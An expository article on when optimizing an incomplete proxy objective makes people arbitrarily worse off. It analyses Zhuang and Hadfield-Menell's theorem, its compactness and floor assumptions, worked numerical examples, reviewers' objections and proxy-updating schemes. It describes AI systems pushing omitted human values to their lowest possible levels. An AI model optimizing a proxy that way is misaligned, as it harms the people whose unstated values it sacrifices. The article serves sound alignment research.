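# When does optimizing an incomplete objective cause unlimited loss? The utility assumptions behind the result

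## Incomplete objectives, true utility and what "arbitrarily costly" means

An incomplete objective is a goal that leaves out some of the things people care about. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to build AI systems that do what people want, study the problems this causes. Schools that chase test scores and governments that chase economic growth run into the same problems. In one mathematical model, under certain assumptions, a system that optimizes an incomplete objective makes people worse off by an amount that has no upper limit. The assumptions concern the shape of people's utility (how much they gain or lose as they get more or less of each thing) and the resources that different goals compete for. Under other assumptions, the loss is finite, and people sometimes even gain.

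King Midas is the usual illustration of an incomplete objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with his story, in which he wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and starves because his food does too. Midas did want gold, but he also wanted to eat, and his wish left that out.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave this argument its modern form. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad for them. The first claim, about where the variables end up, depends on what the system maximizes and what its resources allow. The second, about how bad that is, depends on what people value, and Russell stated it cautiously.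 In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) made the stronger claim that a highly competent machine, together with people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly, is enough to assure catastrophe. Russell also had other problems in mind there, such as machines that act in advance to protect their objectives. Still, going from "may" to "assure" takes extra assumptions, and some of them are about utility.

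### The terms

An attribute is a measurable feature of the world that people care about, such as health. "Measurable" means only that there can be more or less of it, even if nobody has an instrument to measure it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation website whose designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being.

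True utility is the function of all the attributes that measures how good a state of the world is for the people concerned. In the website example, it is the sum of the four attributes. Real cases will be more complicated, and Neth stresses in *Against Proxy Optimization* that nobody has to be able to write the function down. It can reflect moral, aesthetic or purely self-interested concerns.

The proxy is the objective that the system actually optimizes. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the website's designers build their proxy from revenue and engagement quality. Diversity and well-being are omitted attributes, meaning that they affect true utility but are not part of the proxy. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call them "unmentioned".) Neth's examples of proxies include step counts for health and GDP for welfare. The proxies at issue here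 leave attributes out, but a proxy can also fail by weighting a complete set of attributes badly, or by tracking something that people do not value but that tends to accompany what they do value.

The feasible set contains every combination of attributes that the available resources allow. For a household on a fixed income, it is every mix of housing, food and savings that the income can pay for. A floor is the lowest level an attribute can reach. Food cannot go below zero, but savings can fall to the bank's overdraft limit, which might be larger at another bank.

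Marginal utility is the utility that one more unit of an attribute adds. On a cold night, the first blanket has a much higher marginal utility than the fifth. A utility function is strictly concave when each further unit adds less utility than the one before. The square root is a standard example. The first unit adds 1 to utility, the second adds 0.41, and the third adds 0.32.

The last distinction is between ordinal and cardinal utility. Ordinal utility only ranks states. If Ana prefers tea to water and water to seawater, then the scores 2, 1 and 0 describe her preferences, and so do 2, 1 and −1,000. Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the size of the differences between scores, which matters when a choice involves a gamble. With the scores 2, 1 and 0, Ana would swap her water for a gamble between tea and seawater if the chance of tea were above 50%. With 2, 1 and −1,000, the chance of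 tea would have to be above 99.9%. Fishburn (2018), in *Utility Theory and Decision Theory*, credits the economists Hicks and Allen with introducing the two terms in 1934.

Unlimited loss only makes sense for cardinal utility. Neth illustrates this by taking a utility u that can be any real number and replacing it with 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, but no loss can now exceed 1. Someone who accepts only rankings can therefore say that a proxy leaves people worse off than before, but not that it leaves them worse off without limit. Choices between gambles determine utilities up to a zero point and a unit, and changing either cannot make an unlimited loss finite.

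### Ten units of a resource

Suppose someone has 10 units of a resource, such as days of staff time, to divide between two attributes, x and y. Each unit of the resource produces one unit of either attribute, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The feasible set is then every pair of non-negative amounts that adds up to 10 or less. The proxy includes x but omits y.

The proxy's best choice is x = 10, y = 0, because at any other point some of the resource is in y or unused, and moving it into x raises the proxy's score. True utility doesn't affect this choice, so a system that maximizes x will make it however much people value y. But the result requires x and y to share a budget. If y drew on a separate resource, the system would gain nothing by reducing y and might well leave it alone, which is one of the cases that Russell's "often" allows for.

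Even if x and y usually go together, increasing x can still reduce y. In a survey of a hundred towns, those with more x might also have more y because rich towns buy more of both. But within any one budget that is fully spent, more x means less y. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a positive correlation in some reference set of cases does not establish that maximizing the measure will maximize the target. It also states that optimization does not make every proxy harmful, and that the outcome depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

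The loss at the corner depends on the shape of true utility. The table compares an even split with the split that maximizes the proxy, for four utility functions. In the table, "ln" is the natural logarithm, which falls towards minus infinity as its argument nears zero.

| True utility | At x = 5, y = 5 | At x = 10, y = 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + y | 15 | 20 | gain of 5 |
| x + y | 10 | 10 | none |
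| √x + √y | 4.47 | 3.16 | loss of 1.31 |
| ln x + ln y | 3.22 | minus infinity | unlimited loss |

All four functions rise whenever x or y rises, so people want more y in every row. In the top row, omitting y does no harm because people value x more than y, and optimizing the proxy happens to move things in the direction they would have chosen. The bottom row is the Midas case, where no quantity of x makes up for having no y. Each function has its own arbitrary unit, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared between rows, but whether a change is a gain or a loss, and whether it is finite, doesn't depend on the unit.

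### Three limits

A proxy is arbitrarily costly when the loss it causes can be made to exceed any given amount by taking some quantity far enough. The phrase is incomplete until we specify that quantity. The ten-unit example has three candidates, which behave quite differently.

The size of the loss depends partly on the floor, the lowest value y can take. Suppose y can go negative, as savings can turn into debt or trust into hostility, and each unit that y falls below zero frees another unit of resource for x. Let true utility be x + 2y, which is 15 at the even split. With a floor of zero, optimizing the proxy yields a true utility of 10. With a floor of −90, x reaches 100 and true utility is 100 − 180 = −80. With a floor of −990, it is −980. The loss is finite for any given floor, but lowering the floor can make it arbitrarily large. A low floor alone does not cause a loss, because if true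 utility were x + y, it would stay at 10 whatever the floor. The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell uses this limit to show that for any level of utility, some floor is low enough that optimizing the proxy ends at that level or below.

Neth objects that a result of this form does not show whether real floors are that low. In one of his examples, the attributes are happiness and beauty, true utility is their sum, and the proxy counts only happiness. If both start at 2 units, optimizing the proxy drives beauty to its floor of zero but still raises the total slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can lose only 2 units while happiness gains about 2.25.

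Another candidate is the quantity of y that remains, with the floor fixed at zero and the budget at 10. If true utility is ln x + ln y and the system spends the whole budget, utility is 2.20 when one unit of y is left, −2.30 when a hundredth of a unit is left, and −11.5 when a millionth is left. Each further tenfold cut in y lowers utility by about another 2.3, without limit. With the square-root function, utility is 3.26 when a hundredth of a unit of y is left and falls only to 3.16 when none is left.

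Total resources can also grow, from 10 units to R units. If both floors stay at zero and true utility is √x + √y, optimizing the proxy gives x = R and y = 0, with a utility of √R. The best choice is an even split, with a utility of √(2R).

| Total resources | Proxy's choice | Best choice | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 44.7 | 13.1 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 447 | 131 |

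The shortfall grows without limit, so in this sense the proxy is arbitrarily costly. The shortfall is measured against what people could have had, so it grows even though they are better off in each row than in the one above it. The phrase "arbitrarily costly" is therefore accurate here, but it doesn't imply ruin. With the same square-root function, the loss was finite when y ran out but is unlimited when resources grow.

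Some recent models assume that loss is limited. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, restrict true reward to between −1 and 1, so no outcome can be more than 2 worse than another. They define a catastrophe as a result below a chosen safety threshold. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, also assume bounded value, but they let optimizing power go to infinity. Optimizing power is how strongly the system concentrates probability on the states it scores highest. They call an objective catastrophic if, in that limit, the expected value to humans always falls to the lowest value of any state.

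In their railway example, an AI system controls two switches, and humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The system's own scores match the human ones except for the crash, which it scores at 1. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities on the four settings and weights them exponentially by its scores, one of the forms of optimization that Cross and colleagues describe. The expected value to humans then works out to 0.5 with no optimization and about 0.26 at an optimization power of 10. It approaches zero as power increases but never falls below it. More power makes the crash more likely but no worse, whereas in the logarithmic example a more thorough optimizer always finds a worse state.

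A catastrophic loss can therefore be finite, and a loss can be unlimited even while people grow steadily better off. Anyone deciding how much to worry about an incomplete objective still needs to know which assumptions about utility and resources make the loss unlimited, and in which of these limits, and which assumptions keep it finite.

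## The Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell theorem and its assumptions

Much of the recent work on incomplete objectives builds on a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In their introduction, they summarize it as showing that optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy, from any starting point, eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off. This summary leaves out the theorem's condition on how low the omitted attributes can fall, which changes what the theorem implies.

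### The model

A state of the world is a list s of L numbers, one for each attribute. The true utility function U assigns a number to each state. It is continuous, so a small change in the attributes makes only a small change in utility, and it is strictly increasing, so people always want more of every attribute.

The feasible set consists of the states that are within a budget and have no attribute below its floor. The model represents the budget by a constraint function C, and a state s is within budget if C(s) ≤ 0. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses more of the budget. The floor for attribute i is written bᵢ. In the ten-unit example, C(x, y) = x + y − 10 and both floors are zero.

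People cannot change the world themselves in this model. They give a machine a continuous proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and is strictly increasing in each of those J. The machine starts from an initial state and can follow any continuous path through feasible states, as long as the proxy approaches its supremum, the smallest number that no feasible state's score exceeds. The model needs a supremum rather than a maximum because some proxies can rise forever. It doesn't fix the machine's speed, so its results describe where the path ends up but not how soon. Neth, quoting Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, counts this as a real limitation.

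### Omitted attributes end at their floors

By Theorem 1, if the path converges to some state s*, then every omitted attribute is at its floor in s*. To prove this by contradiction, suppose some omitted attribute k is above its floor in s*. Because C is strictly increasing, lowering k slightly, while keeping it above the floor, reduces the cost and leaves some of the budget free. Because C is also continuous, some small increase in a proxy attribute j fits into the free part of the budget. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than s*, since the proxy increases with j and does not depend on k. This is a contradiction, because the path brings the proxy to its supremum at s*, so no feasible state can score higher.

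This argument does not involve true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result is unsurprising and that the end state "may not even be suboptimal". Neth adds that the theorem still holds if people care only about x and the proxy tracks only y, perhaps because y usually accompanies x. Optimizing y then drives x to its lowest possible value.

The attributes share a budget because the constraint function is strictly increasing. If x and y had separate budgets of 10 units each, the constraint function would be the larger of x − 10 and y − 10, which is increasing but not strictly so. The swap in the proof would be impossible at x = 10 and y = 7.

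### Compactness

To get from the floors to a conclusion about harm, the theorem needs a condition that links utility to the budget. For every utility level u, the set of states that are within the budget and have utility of at least u must be compact. In ordinary space, a set is compact if it contains its boundary and fits inside some finite box. These sets always contain their boundaries because U and C are continuous, so the condition only requires each set to fit inside a box. The floors don't restrict membership in these sets, so a state can belong even if one of its attributes is far below its floor.

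Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put the idea loosely: push the world too far in any direction, and it becomes either infeasible or undesirable.

In an example based on one of Neth's, x (happiness) is on the horizontal axis and y (beauty) is on the vertical axis. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. The affordable states lie below and to the left of a curve that passes through the point where x and y are both 3.32, then bends downwards and becomes almost vertical. The curve never reaches x = 4.32, because 2 to the power 4.32 is 20. The states worth at least u lie on or above a straight line that slopes down at 45 degrees. The curve and the line enclose the affordable states worth at least u. Lowering u moves the line down and enlarges this region, but the line always meets the curve at both ends. The region is therefore bounded for every u, and compactness holds.

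Now let the budget be x + y ≤ 5 and true utility be x + 2y. The edges of the budget and of the set of states worth at least u are both straight lines, but the second is less steep, so they cross once. The states within the budget that are worth at least u form a wedge between the lines, up and to the left of the crossing. This wedge is not compact, because x can fall forever while y rises forever, and true utility keeps rising along the edge of the budget.

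In this second world, a proxy that includes only y does no harm. It ends at y = 5 with a true utility of 10 if the floor of x is zero, and at y = 105 with a true utility of 110 if the floor is −100. But a proxy that includes only x ends at x = 105 with a true utility of −95 if the floor of y is −100. Under compactness, every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm, so one harmless proxy is enough to show that compactness fails. Even when it fails, some proxies may still be ruinous.

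### The theorem and its proof

Optimization is u-costly if true utility ends up at u or below, whatever path the machine takes. By Theorem 2, compactness holds if and only if, for every utility level u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor of k is below B.

The proof that compactness leads to costly optimization has four steps.

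1. Choose u, the proxy, the omitted attribute k and the floors of all the other attributes. Ignore the floor of k for now. Let G be the set of affordable states that respect the other floors and are worth at least u. If G is empty, every feasible state is worth less than u and there is nothing left to prove.
2. If G is not empty, it is compact, because it is a closed part of a compact set. A continuous function always has a highest value on a compact set. So among all the states in G, some state g has the highest proxy score.
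3. Starting from g, make the same swap as in Theorem 1: lower k a little and raise a proxy attribute a little, within the budget. The new state has a higher proxy score than g, so it cannot be in G. It is affordable and respects the other floors, so it must be worth less than u.
4. Let B be the level of k in the new state. If the floor of k is below B, the new state is feasible. The proxy's supremum is then higher than the score of any state worth u or more. A path on which the proxy converges to its supremum must therefore leave G at some point and never return.

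Step 2 requires compactness. Without it, G may have no best state, because the proxy can keep rising among states that are all worth at least u, as it does in the wedge.

The model also allows paths on which the proxy repeatedly approaches its supremum without converging to it. On those paths, true utility repeatedly falls below u.

To prove the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that compactness fails, then construct one proxy and one path that keeps returning to states with utility at least u. This shows that the guarantee fails for at least one proxy, as it does for y above, but not how many others it fails for.

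### Why the order of the quantifiers matters

Under Theorem 2, for any level of utility, however low, some floor is low enough that optimization ends at or below that level. The floor can depend on the level chosen, so it doesn't follow that any single floor allows unlimited loss.

With fixed floors, the loss in this model is always finite. Every feasible state has each attribute at or above its floor, and U is increasing, so no feasible state is worse than the one with every attribute at its floor, which has finite utility. "Arbitrarily costly" therefore refers to losses across different worlds with lower and lower floors, not to a loss that grows without limit in one world as the machine keeps optimizing.

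In Neth's example, happiness (x) is the proxy and beauty (y) is omitted, and the outcome depends heavily on the floor under beauty. The best feasible state has both at 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. The table shows where optimizing the proxy ends for four different floors and compares those results with two starting points.

| Floor of y | Final x | Final true utility | Change from (2, 2) | Change from (3, 3) |
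|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | +0.25 | −1.75 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 | −4.68 | −6.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 | −99.68 | −101.68 |

Compactness holds in every row because it doesn't depend on the floors, yet the outcome ranges from a gain of 2 to a loss of more than 100. The theorem goes from utility to floor, and the table can be read the same way. For true utility to end at 4 or less, the floor must be about −0.26 or lower. For 0 or less, it must be about −4.32 or lower, and for −100 or less, about −104.32 or lower.

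The bottom two rows also depend on the assumption that the machine optimizes completely. Lowering beauty from −5 to −100 raises happiness by only about 0.002. A machine that stopped once happiness was within 0.01 of its upper limit could leave beauty at about −2.9 and true utility at about 1.5, even if the floor were −100. The theorem doesn't cover such a machine, because it requires the proxy to approach its supremum.

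So we need to know how low the omitted attributes can go before we can conclude from the theorem that a particular system will do harm. After the proof, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list two key criteria, compactness and a sufficiently low floor for at least one omitted attribute. The supplement to an earlier draft, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), has the same theorem, but its commentary names only compactness as the key criterion. The published introduction and some later accounts also leave out the floor. Cross and colleagues, for example, describe the result as conditions under which all proxies that lack one attribute are catastrophic. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research edited by Rohin Shah, is more careful. It lists low minimum values first among the conditions for the AI system to be worse than no system at all.

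Marklund and colleagues cite the theorem among works whose catastrophic scenarios may or may not be easy to avoid. The top row of the table shows one way to avoid them. If an unbreakable rule keeps beauty at 2 or above, optimizing even a proxy that ignores beauty leads close to the best state. Such a rule requires somebody who knows that beauty matters and can measure it, and who could then probably have included it in the proxy.

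The theorem doesn't cover the Midas case, in which utility falls to minus infinity as food runs out. It requires U to have a finite value for every combination of attribute values, including negative ones, and a logarithmic utility has no finite value at zero or below. Unlimited loss when attributes can't fall below a fixed minimum has a different cause and needs a separate argument.

### Conditions that guarantee compactness

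Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give three simpler conditions that together guarantee it. This is their Proposition 1. It uses the idea of sensitivity, the utility gained from an attribute per unit of resource spent on it, or marginal utility divided by marginal cost. The conditions are:

- **Falling sensitivity.** The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute increases, and it tends to zero.
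- **Separability.** U and C are both additively separable: each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute alone.
- **A minimum marginal cost.** One more unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount.

For example, a budget of x + y ≤ 10 with U = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ meets all three. Utility is highest, at about −0.01, when both attributes are 5. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x pushes y to its floor, and utility falls to about −1 if that floor is 0, −148 if it is −5, and −22,000 if it is −10.

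The proof follows a straight line away from a feasible state. If no attribute falls along the line, the minimum marginal cost ensures that the budget eventually runs out, so at least one attribute must keep falling for the line to continue forever. The falling attribute's sensitivity stays at least as high as it was at the start, while the sensitivity of any rising attribute approaches zero. From some point on, moving a unit of resource away from the falling attribute loses more utility than it gains elsewhere, and the net loss per unit does not approach zero. The minimum marginal cost also ensures that the amount of resource moved keeps growing, so utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever direction the line takes.

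The wedge example shows why the theorem needs falling sensitivity. In this example the condition fails, because x always yields 1 unit of utility per unit of resource and y always yields 2. Moving resources from x to y therefore always raises utility, so the set of states with utility of at least u is unbounded.

An example with the same budget, x + y ≤ 10, but with U = −e⁻ˣ⁻ʸ shows why the theorem needs separability. If y stays fixed, each increase in x adds less utility, and the sensitivity of utility to x tends to zero as required. The marginal cost is always 1. But utility depends only on the total of x and y, so people are equally happy with 10 and 0 or with 1,010 and −1,000. As y falls, x becomes more valuable, by exactly enough to make up for the loss. Separability excludes this by making the value of x independent of y.

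The minimum marginal cost assumption rules out a constraint that never binds. For example, let C = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ and U = −e⁻²ˣ − e⁻²ʸ. Both functions are separable, and the sensitivities fall to zero. C increases with x and y but stays below zero, so every state is feasible. A machine can therefore increase x without limit while leaving y unchanged.

Together, the conditions require utility to be unbounded below. As an attribute falls, its sensitivity cannot shrink and its marginal cost cannot drop below the minimum, so each lost unit reduces utility by at least some fixed amount. Neth shows that compactness alone rules out any utility function with a lower bound.

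The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the happiness and beauty example, the marginal cost of beauty approaches zero as beauty falls, which breaks the third condition, but compactness still holds. The Alignment Newsletter summary is slightly misleading because it lists a minimum marginal cost among the conditions for harm but doesn't say that harm can occur without one.

### The recommender example

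In the earlier content recommendation example, true utility is the sum of four attributes. The proxy includes revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell limit the sum of the squares of the four attributes to at most 100, a budget that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page.

The best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy weights its two attributes equally, optimizing it leaves each of them at 7.07 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.14. The total would be 10 with a one-attribute proxy and 17.32 with an equally weighted three-attribute proxy. The shortfall from the optimum shrinks as the proxy includes more attributes.

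Whether people end up worse off than they began depends on the starting state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that a chronological or random ranking gives high diversity and well-being at first. Suppose those two begin at 7 each, and revenue and engagement quality begin at 1 each. This state uses the whole budget and has a true utility of 16. If the machine shifts attention evenly from the first pair to the second, true utility rises to 20 and then falls to 14.14, much like the curve they plot. If diversity and well-being instead begin at 5 each, with the other two still at 1, true utility starts at only 12, and optimizing the same proxy leaves people better off by 2.14.

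Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that utility eventually drops below its starting value for every pair of proxy attributes because the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. The example meets the compactness condition but breaks an assumption of the model, because its constraint function is not increasing below zero. The square of −3 is 9, so a diversity of −3 uses as much of the budget as a diversity of 3. To make room for more revenue, a machine will reduce diversity to zero and stop there. Lowering the floors to −5 or −100 doesn't change the outcome (the proxy still ends at 14.14), so the example can show a loss but not an arbitrarily large one.

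A small change to the budget makes the loss unlimited again. Positive values are still squared, but each unit by which diversity or well-being falls below zero now frees one more unit of the budget. Optimizing the proxy then ends at a true utility of 4.83 with both floors at −5, and about −175.5 with both at −100. The two versions of the budget are identical above zero. They differ only in whether a website can keep gaining revenue by making a bad community worse, which depends on how websites work and can't be derived from the mathematics.

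### The reviewers' objection

The theorem appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, whose anonymous reviewers questioned its assumptions. In NeurIPS's *Review 1* (2020), the first reviewer summarized the main result as roughly that an optimal agent can do badly without limit if some possible states are bad without limit. According to the full set of NeurIPS reviews, the same reviewer thought that the strict-increase assumptions were "doing a lot of work" and that a hasty reader might read too much into the theorems. The reviewer suggested a linear utility function, a convex feasible region (one with no dents) and a picture for each theorem. A second reviewer said the paper had not justified some of its assumptions, including that utility is continuous and strictly increasing. A fourth doubted that a single number computed from a fixed list of attributes could capture human preferences.

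The two researchers replied that continuous, increasing utility functions are standard in economics, that only Proposition 1 needs separability, and that they would present the results with a linear utility function and a convex constraint. The first reviewer then raised the paper's score to 7. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), which gives the conference's overall verdict, also records the concern that the conditions were "not very transparent" and calls the proposed fix quite reasonable. The published paper kept the general theorems and added the recommender example, with a linear utility function and a convex constraint, to make the assumptions easier to see, but this example breaks the assumption about C.

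The first reviewer was right about the budget. Both proofs rely on the swap, which works only if cutting an omitted attribute always allows the proxy to increase, however far that attribute has already fallen. The second reviewer's worry about utility matters less, because the four-step proof never uses the assumption that U is increasing. It uses only compactness, which is compatible with some utility functions that fall when people have too much of something. The appeal to standard economics also doesn't explain the floors. In the usual theory of consumer choice, consumption can't be negative, so the floors are fixed at zero.

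### Proxies that leave nothing out

Cross and colleagues ask what happens if the proxy includes every attribute but trades them off wrongly. They keep the assumption that true utility is increasing, but replace the constraint function and the floors with any bounded feasible set. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. They show that optimizing some increasing proxy that depends on every attribute will bring true utility down to a given level or lower if and only if some state on the frontier has true utility that low. In one of their examples, an AI system buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant, and its objective rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The objective can still be highest when satisfaction has been sacrificed completely.

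The same thing can happen with happiness (x) and beauty (y). If the minimum value of beauty is zero and the proxy is x + wy, optimizing the proxy with any weight w below 1/19 drives beauty to zero, just as leaving beauty out would.

With a floor of −100, the proxy that omits beauty ends at a true utility of −95.68, while a proxy that gives beauty a weight of one hundredth ends with beauty at about −2.3 and a true utility of about 1.97. The machine stops there because further cuts to beauty would free too little of the budget to outweigh even that small penalty. The theorem of Cross and colleagues still applies, so some proxy that includes beauty does as badly as one that omits it, but if the weight on beauty is fixed, it would have to be less than one part in 10³¹. Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The benefit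 of including beauty also depends on the shape of the budget. If giving up a unit of beauty always allowed the same gain in happiness, however little beauty was left, a weight of one hundredth would not stop the machine before it reached the floor.

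## Diminishing marginal utility and the turning point

In the recommender example, true utility rose from 16 to 20 before falling to 14.14. Diminishing marginal utility usually explains such early gains and later losses. While people have little of the proxy attribute and plenty of the omitted one, moving resources into the proxy attribute raises their utility. As the machine continues, each further unit of the proxy attribute adds less utility, and each lost unit of the omitted attribute takes more away. At some point further shifts lower utility, but the machine keeps making them because its objective doesn't depend on the omitted attribute.

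### Where true utility peaks

Sensitivity, or utility gained per unit of resource, tells us exactly where the turn comes. Suppose the machine moves a small amount of resource, r, from an omitted attribute y to a proxy attribute x. The extra x adds r times the sensitivity of x to true utility, and the lost y subtracts r times the sensitivity of y. The net change is about

r × (sensitivity of x − sensitivity of y).

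True utility therefore rises while x has the higher sensitivity, peaks where the two sensitivities are equal, and then falls. If x and y contribute separately to utility and both have diminishing returns, every transfer lowers the sensitivity of x and raises that of y. The difference between the sensitivities can then change sign only once, so there is only one peak.

In the ten-unit example with U = ln x + ln y, one unit of resource produces one unit of either attribute, so the sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y.

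| x, y | Sensitivity of x | Sensitivity of y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 2.77 |
| 4, 6 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 3.18 |
| 5, 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.22 |
| 6, 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 3.18 |
| 8, 2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 2.77 |
| 9, 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 2.20 |

A machine that starts at (2, 8) and maximizes x raises true utility until it reaches (5, 5). Utility then falls, returning to its starting level at (8, 2), and any further increase in x leaves people worse off than they were at the start. If the machine starts at (8, 2) instead, true utility falls immediately. Both runs have the same proxy, budget, utility function and end state, so an early improvement shows only that the machine started before the peak.

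### What curvature does and doesn't do

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace the peak to "either decreasing marginal utility or increasing opportunity cost". Either one makes sensitivity to an attribute fall as its level rises. The recommender example has a linear utility function, so its peak comes entirely from costs. The budget limits the sum of the squared attribute levels, so an attribute at level s has a marginal cost of 2s and a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and only 0.07 for diversity and well-being. At the peak, it is 0.1 for all four.

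If neither utility nor cost is curved, there is no turn, but there can still be unlimited loss. In the earlier example with U = x + 2y and x + y at most 5, the sensitivities are 1 and 2 everywhere. A machine that maximizes x spends the whole budget, so x = 5 − y and

U = (5 − y) + 2y = 5 + y.

Without a floor, y falls forever, and true utility falls by one unit for each unit of y, with no early gain. This loss doesn't depend on diminishing marginal utility. It requires only an omitted attribute that has a higher sensitivity than the proxy attribute and can fall without limit. The other proxy, which counts only y, is still harmless.

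Diminishing returns can remove that safe choice. If they are strong enough, the sensitivity of whichever attribute the machine increases will eventually drop below that of the attribute it is cutting, so every incomplete proxy has a turning point. Weaker diminishing returns may not be enough. Suppose x and y take the same resources per unit, the marginal utility of x rises as x falls but stays below 1, and the marginal utility of y falls as y grows but stays above 2. Moving resources from x to y then always helps, even though both attributes have diminishing returns. A turning point requires the sensitivities to cross, which is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sufficient conditions require each of them to tend to zero.

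### Why the fall has no end

Let f(t) be true utility after the omitted attribute has fallen by t units. If f is concave and t can grow forever, then once f starts to fall, it falls without limit.

To prove this, take two points a and b, with b later than a and f(b) lower than f(a). The average slope between them is negative. Call it −m. The slope of a concave function never increases, so the average slope from b to any later point t is −m or steeper. Therefore

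f(t) ≤ f(b) − m(t − b),

and the right-hand side goes to minus infinity as t grows.

For example, let U = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ and let the budget line be x + y = 0. True utility peaks at −2, where both attributes are zero. At y = −1, utility is −3.09, so m is 1.09. The proof guarantees that utility is no higher than −7.4 at y = −5. The actual value is about −148, because the slope keeps getting steeper. The example is symmetrical, so a proxy that counts only y causes the same loss.

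The argument also works for curved budgets, provided that true utility is concave and increasing and the set of feasible states is convex. In the happiness and beauty example, the proof requires only that happiness can never exceed 4.32 and that beauty can fall without limit.

If an attribute can't fall below some minimum, the path ends there, so the loss can stay finite, as it did with √x + √y. The proof also implies that if a utility function has a lower bound and starts to fall along an endless path, it can't stay concave along that path, so its decline must slow at some point.

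### Changing the proxy along the way

If the harm begins where the sensitivities cross, people could replace the proxy before that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this in a version of their model where a person can give the machine a new proxy, or switch it off, at regular intervals. They assume true utility is concave and the cost function is convex, so marginal costs don't fall as attributes increase.

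Regular updates alone do not guarantee an improvement (Proposition 3). A machine that is free to raise the proxy in any way might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, so the best result a person can guarantee is no change, by switching the machine off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which never changes attributes more than its proxy gain requires. An efficient recommender can still reduce content diversity, but only in exchange for revenue or engagement.

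Theorem 3 then gives a local guarantee. The designer finds the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state. The proxy is true utility as a function of those J attributes, with all the others fixed at their current values in the formula. Close enough to the current state, every efficient move that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it shifts resources from attributes with lower sensitivities to attributes with higher ones. Proposition 4 adds that true utility improves steadily if the machine is too slow to leave this neighborhood before the next update. One of the conference's reviewers described these two results as roughly gradient descent, which improves a function by small steps in its steepest direction.

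The ten-unit example shows why the machine's speed must be limited. From (2, 8), the designer chooses x as the proxy and keeps it until (5, 5). Suppose the machine moves one unit between updates and has reached (4.5, 5.5). The proxy is still x, so the next move is to (5.5, 4.5), which is no better. Moving two units from the same point would make things worse.

The local guarantee can also stop holding early, because it requires the J chosen attributes to have strictly higher sensitivities than the rest. Suppose three attributes share 12 units, true utility is the sum of their logarithms, and the proxy can include only one attribute. At (2, 2, 8), the first two attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. Optimizing a proxy for the first might move a unit from the second rather than the plentiful third, which lowers true utility from 3.47 to 3.18.

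Proposition 5 avoids such ties by using a proxy that contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, while the machine holds all the others constant. Starting from (2, 2, 8), the machine evens out the first and third attributes, giving (5, 2, 5), and then the second attribute and one of the others, giving (3.5, 3.5, 5). True utility rises from 3.47 to 3.91 to 4.11, and further rounds bring it towards its maximum of 4.16 at (4, 4, 4). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to an optimal state.

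The main objection is that the designer needs to know too much. In the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer pointed out that computing sensitivities requires the true utility function and the cost function. A designer who had the true utility function could give it to the machine instead of a proxy. The reviewer also doubted that freezing the omitted attributes is desirable. If the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, the machine would have to keep cutting the tree back. Neth adds that because different attributes enter the proxy at different times, the designer must be able to measure all of them, which removes the main reason for using a proxy.

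The procedure requires knowing only which attributes currently matter most per unit of resource and how to trade off a few of them near the current state. People can sometimes judge this without being able to write down their whole utility function. But they would have to judge the attributes they find hardest to measure, since those are the most likely to be missing from the proxy.

### Stopping when things get worse

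Neth proposes a less demanding rule called "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the machine optimize it, and stop it as soon as true utility starts to fall. They then look for a better proxy and repeat. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not how good things are or what any of the sensitivities are.

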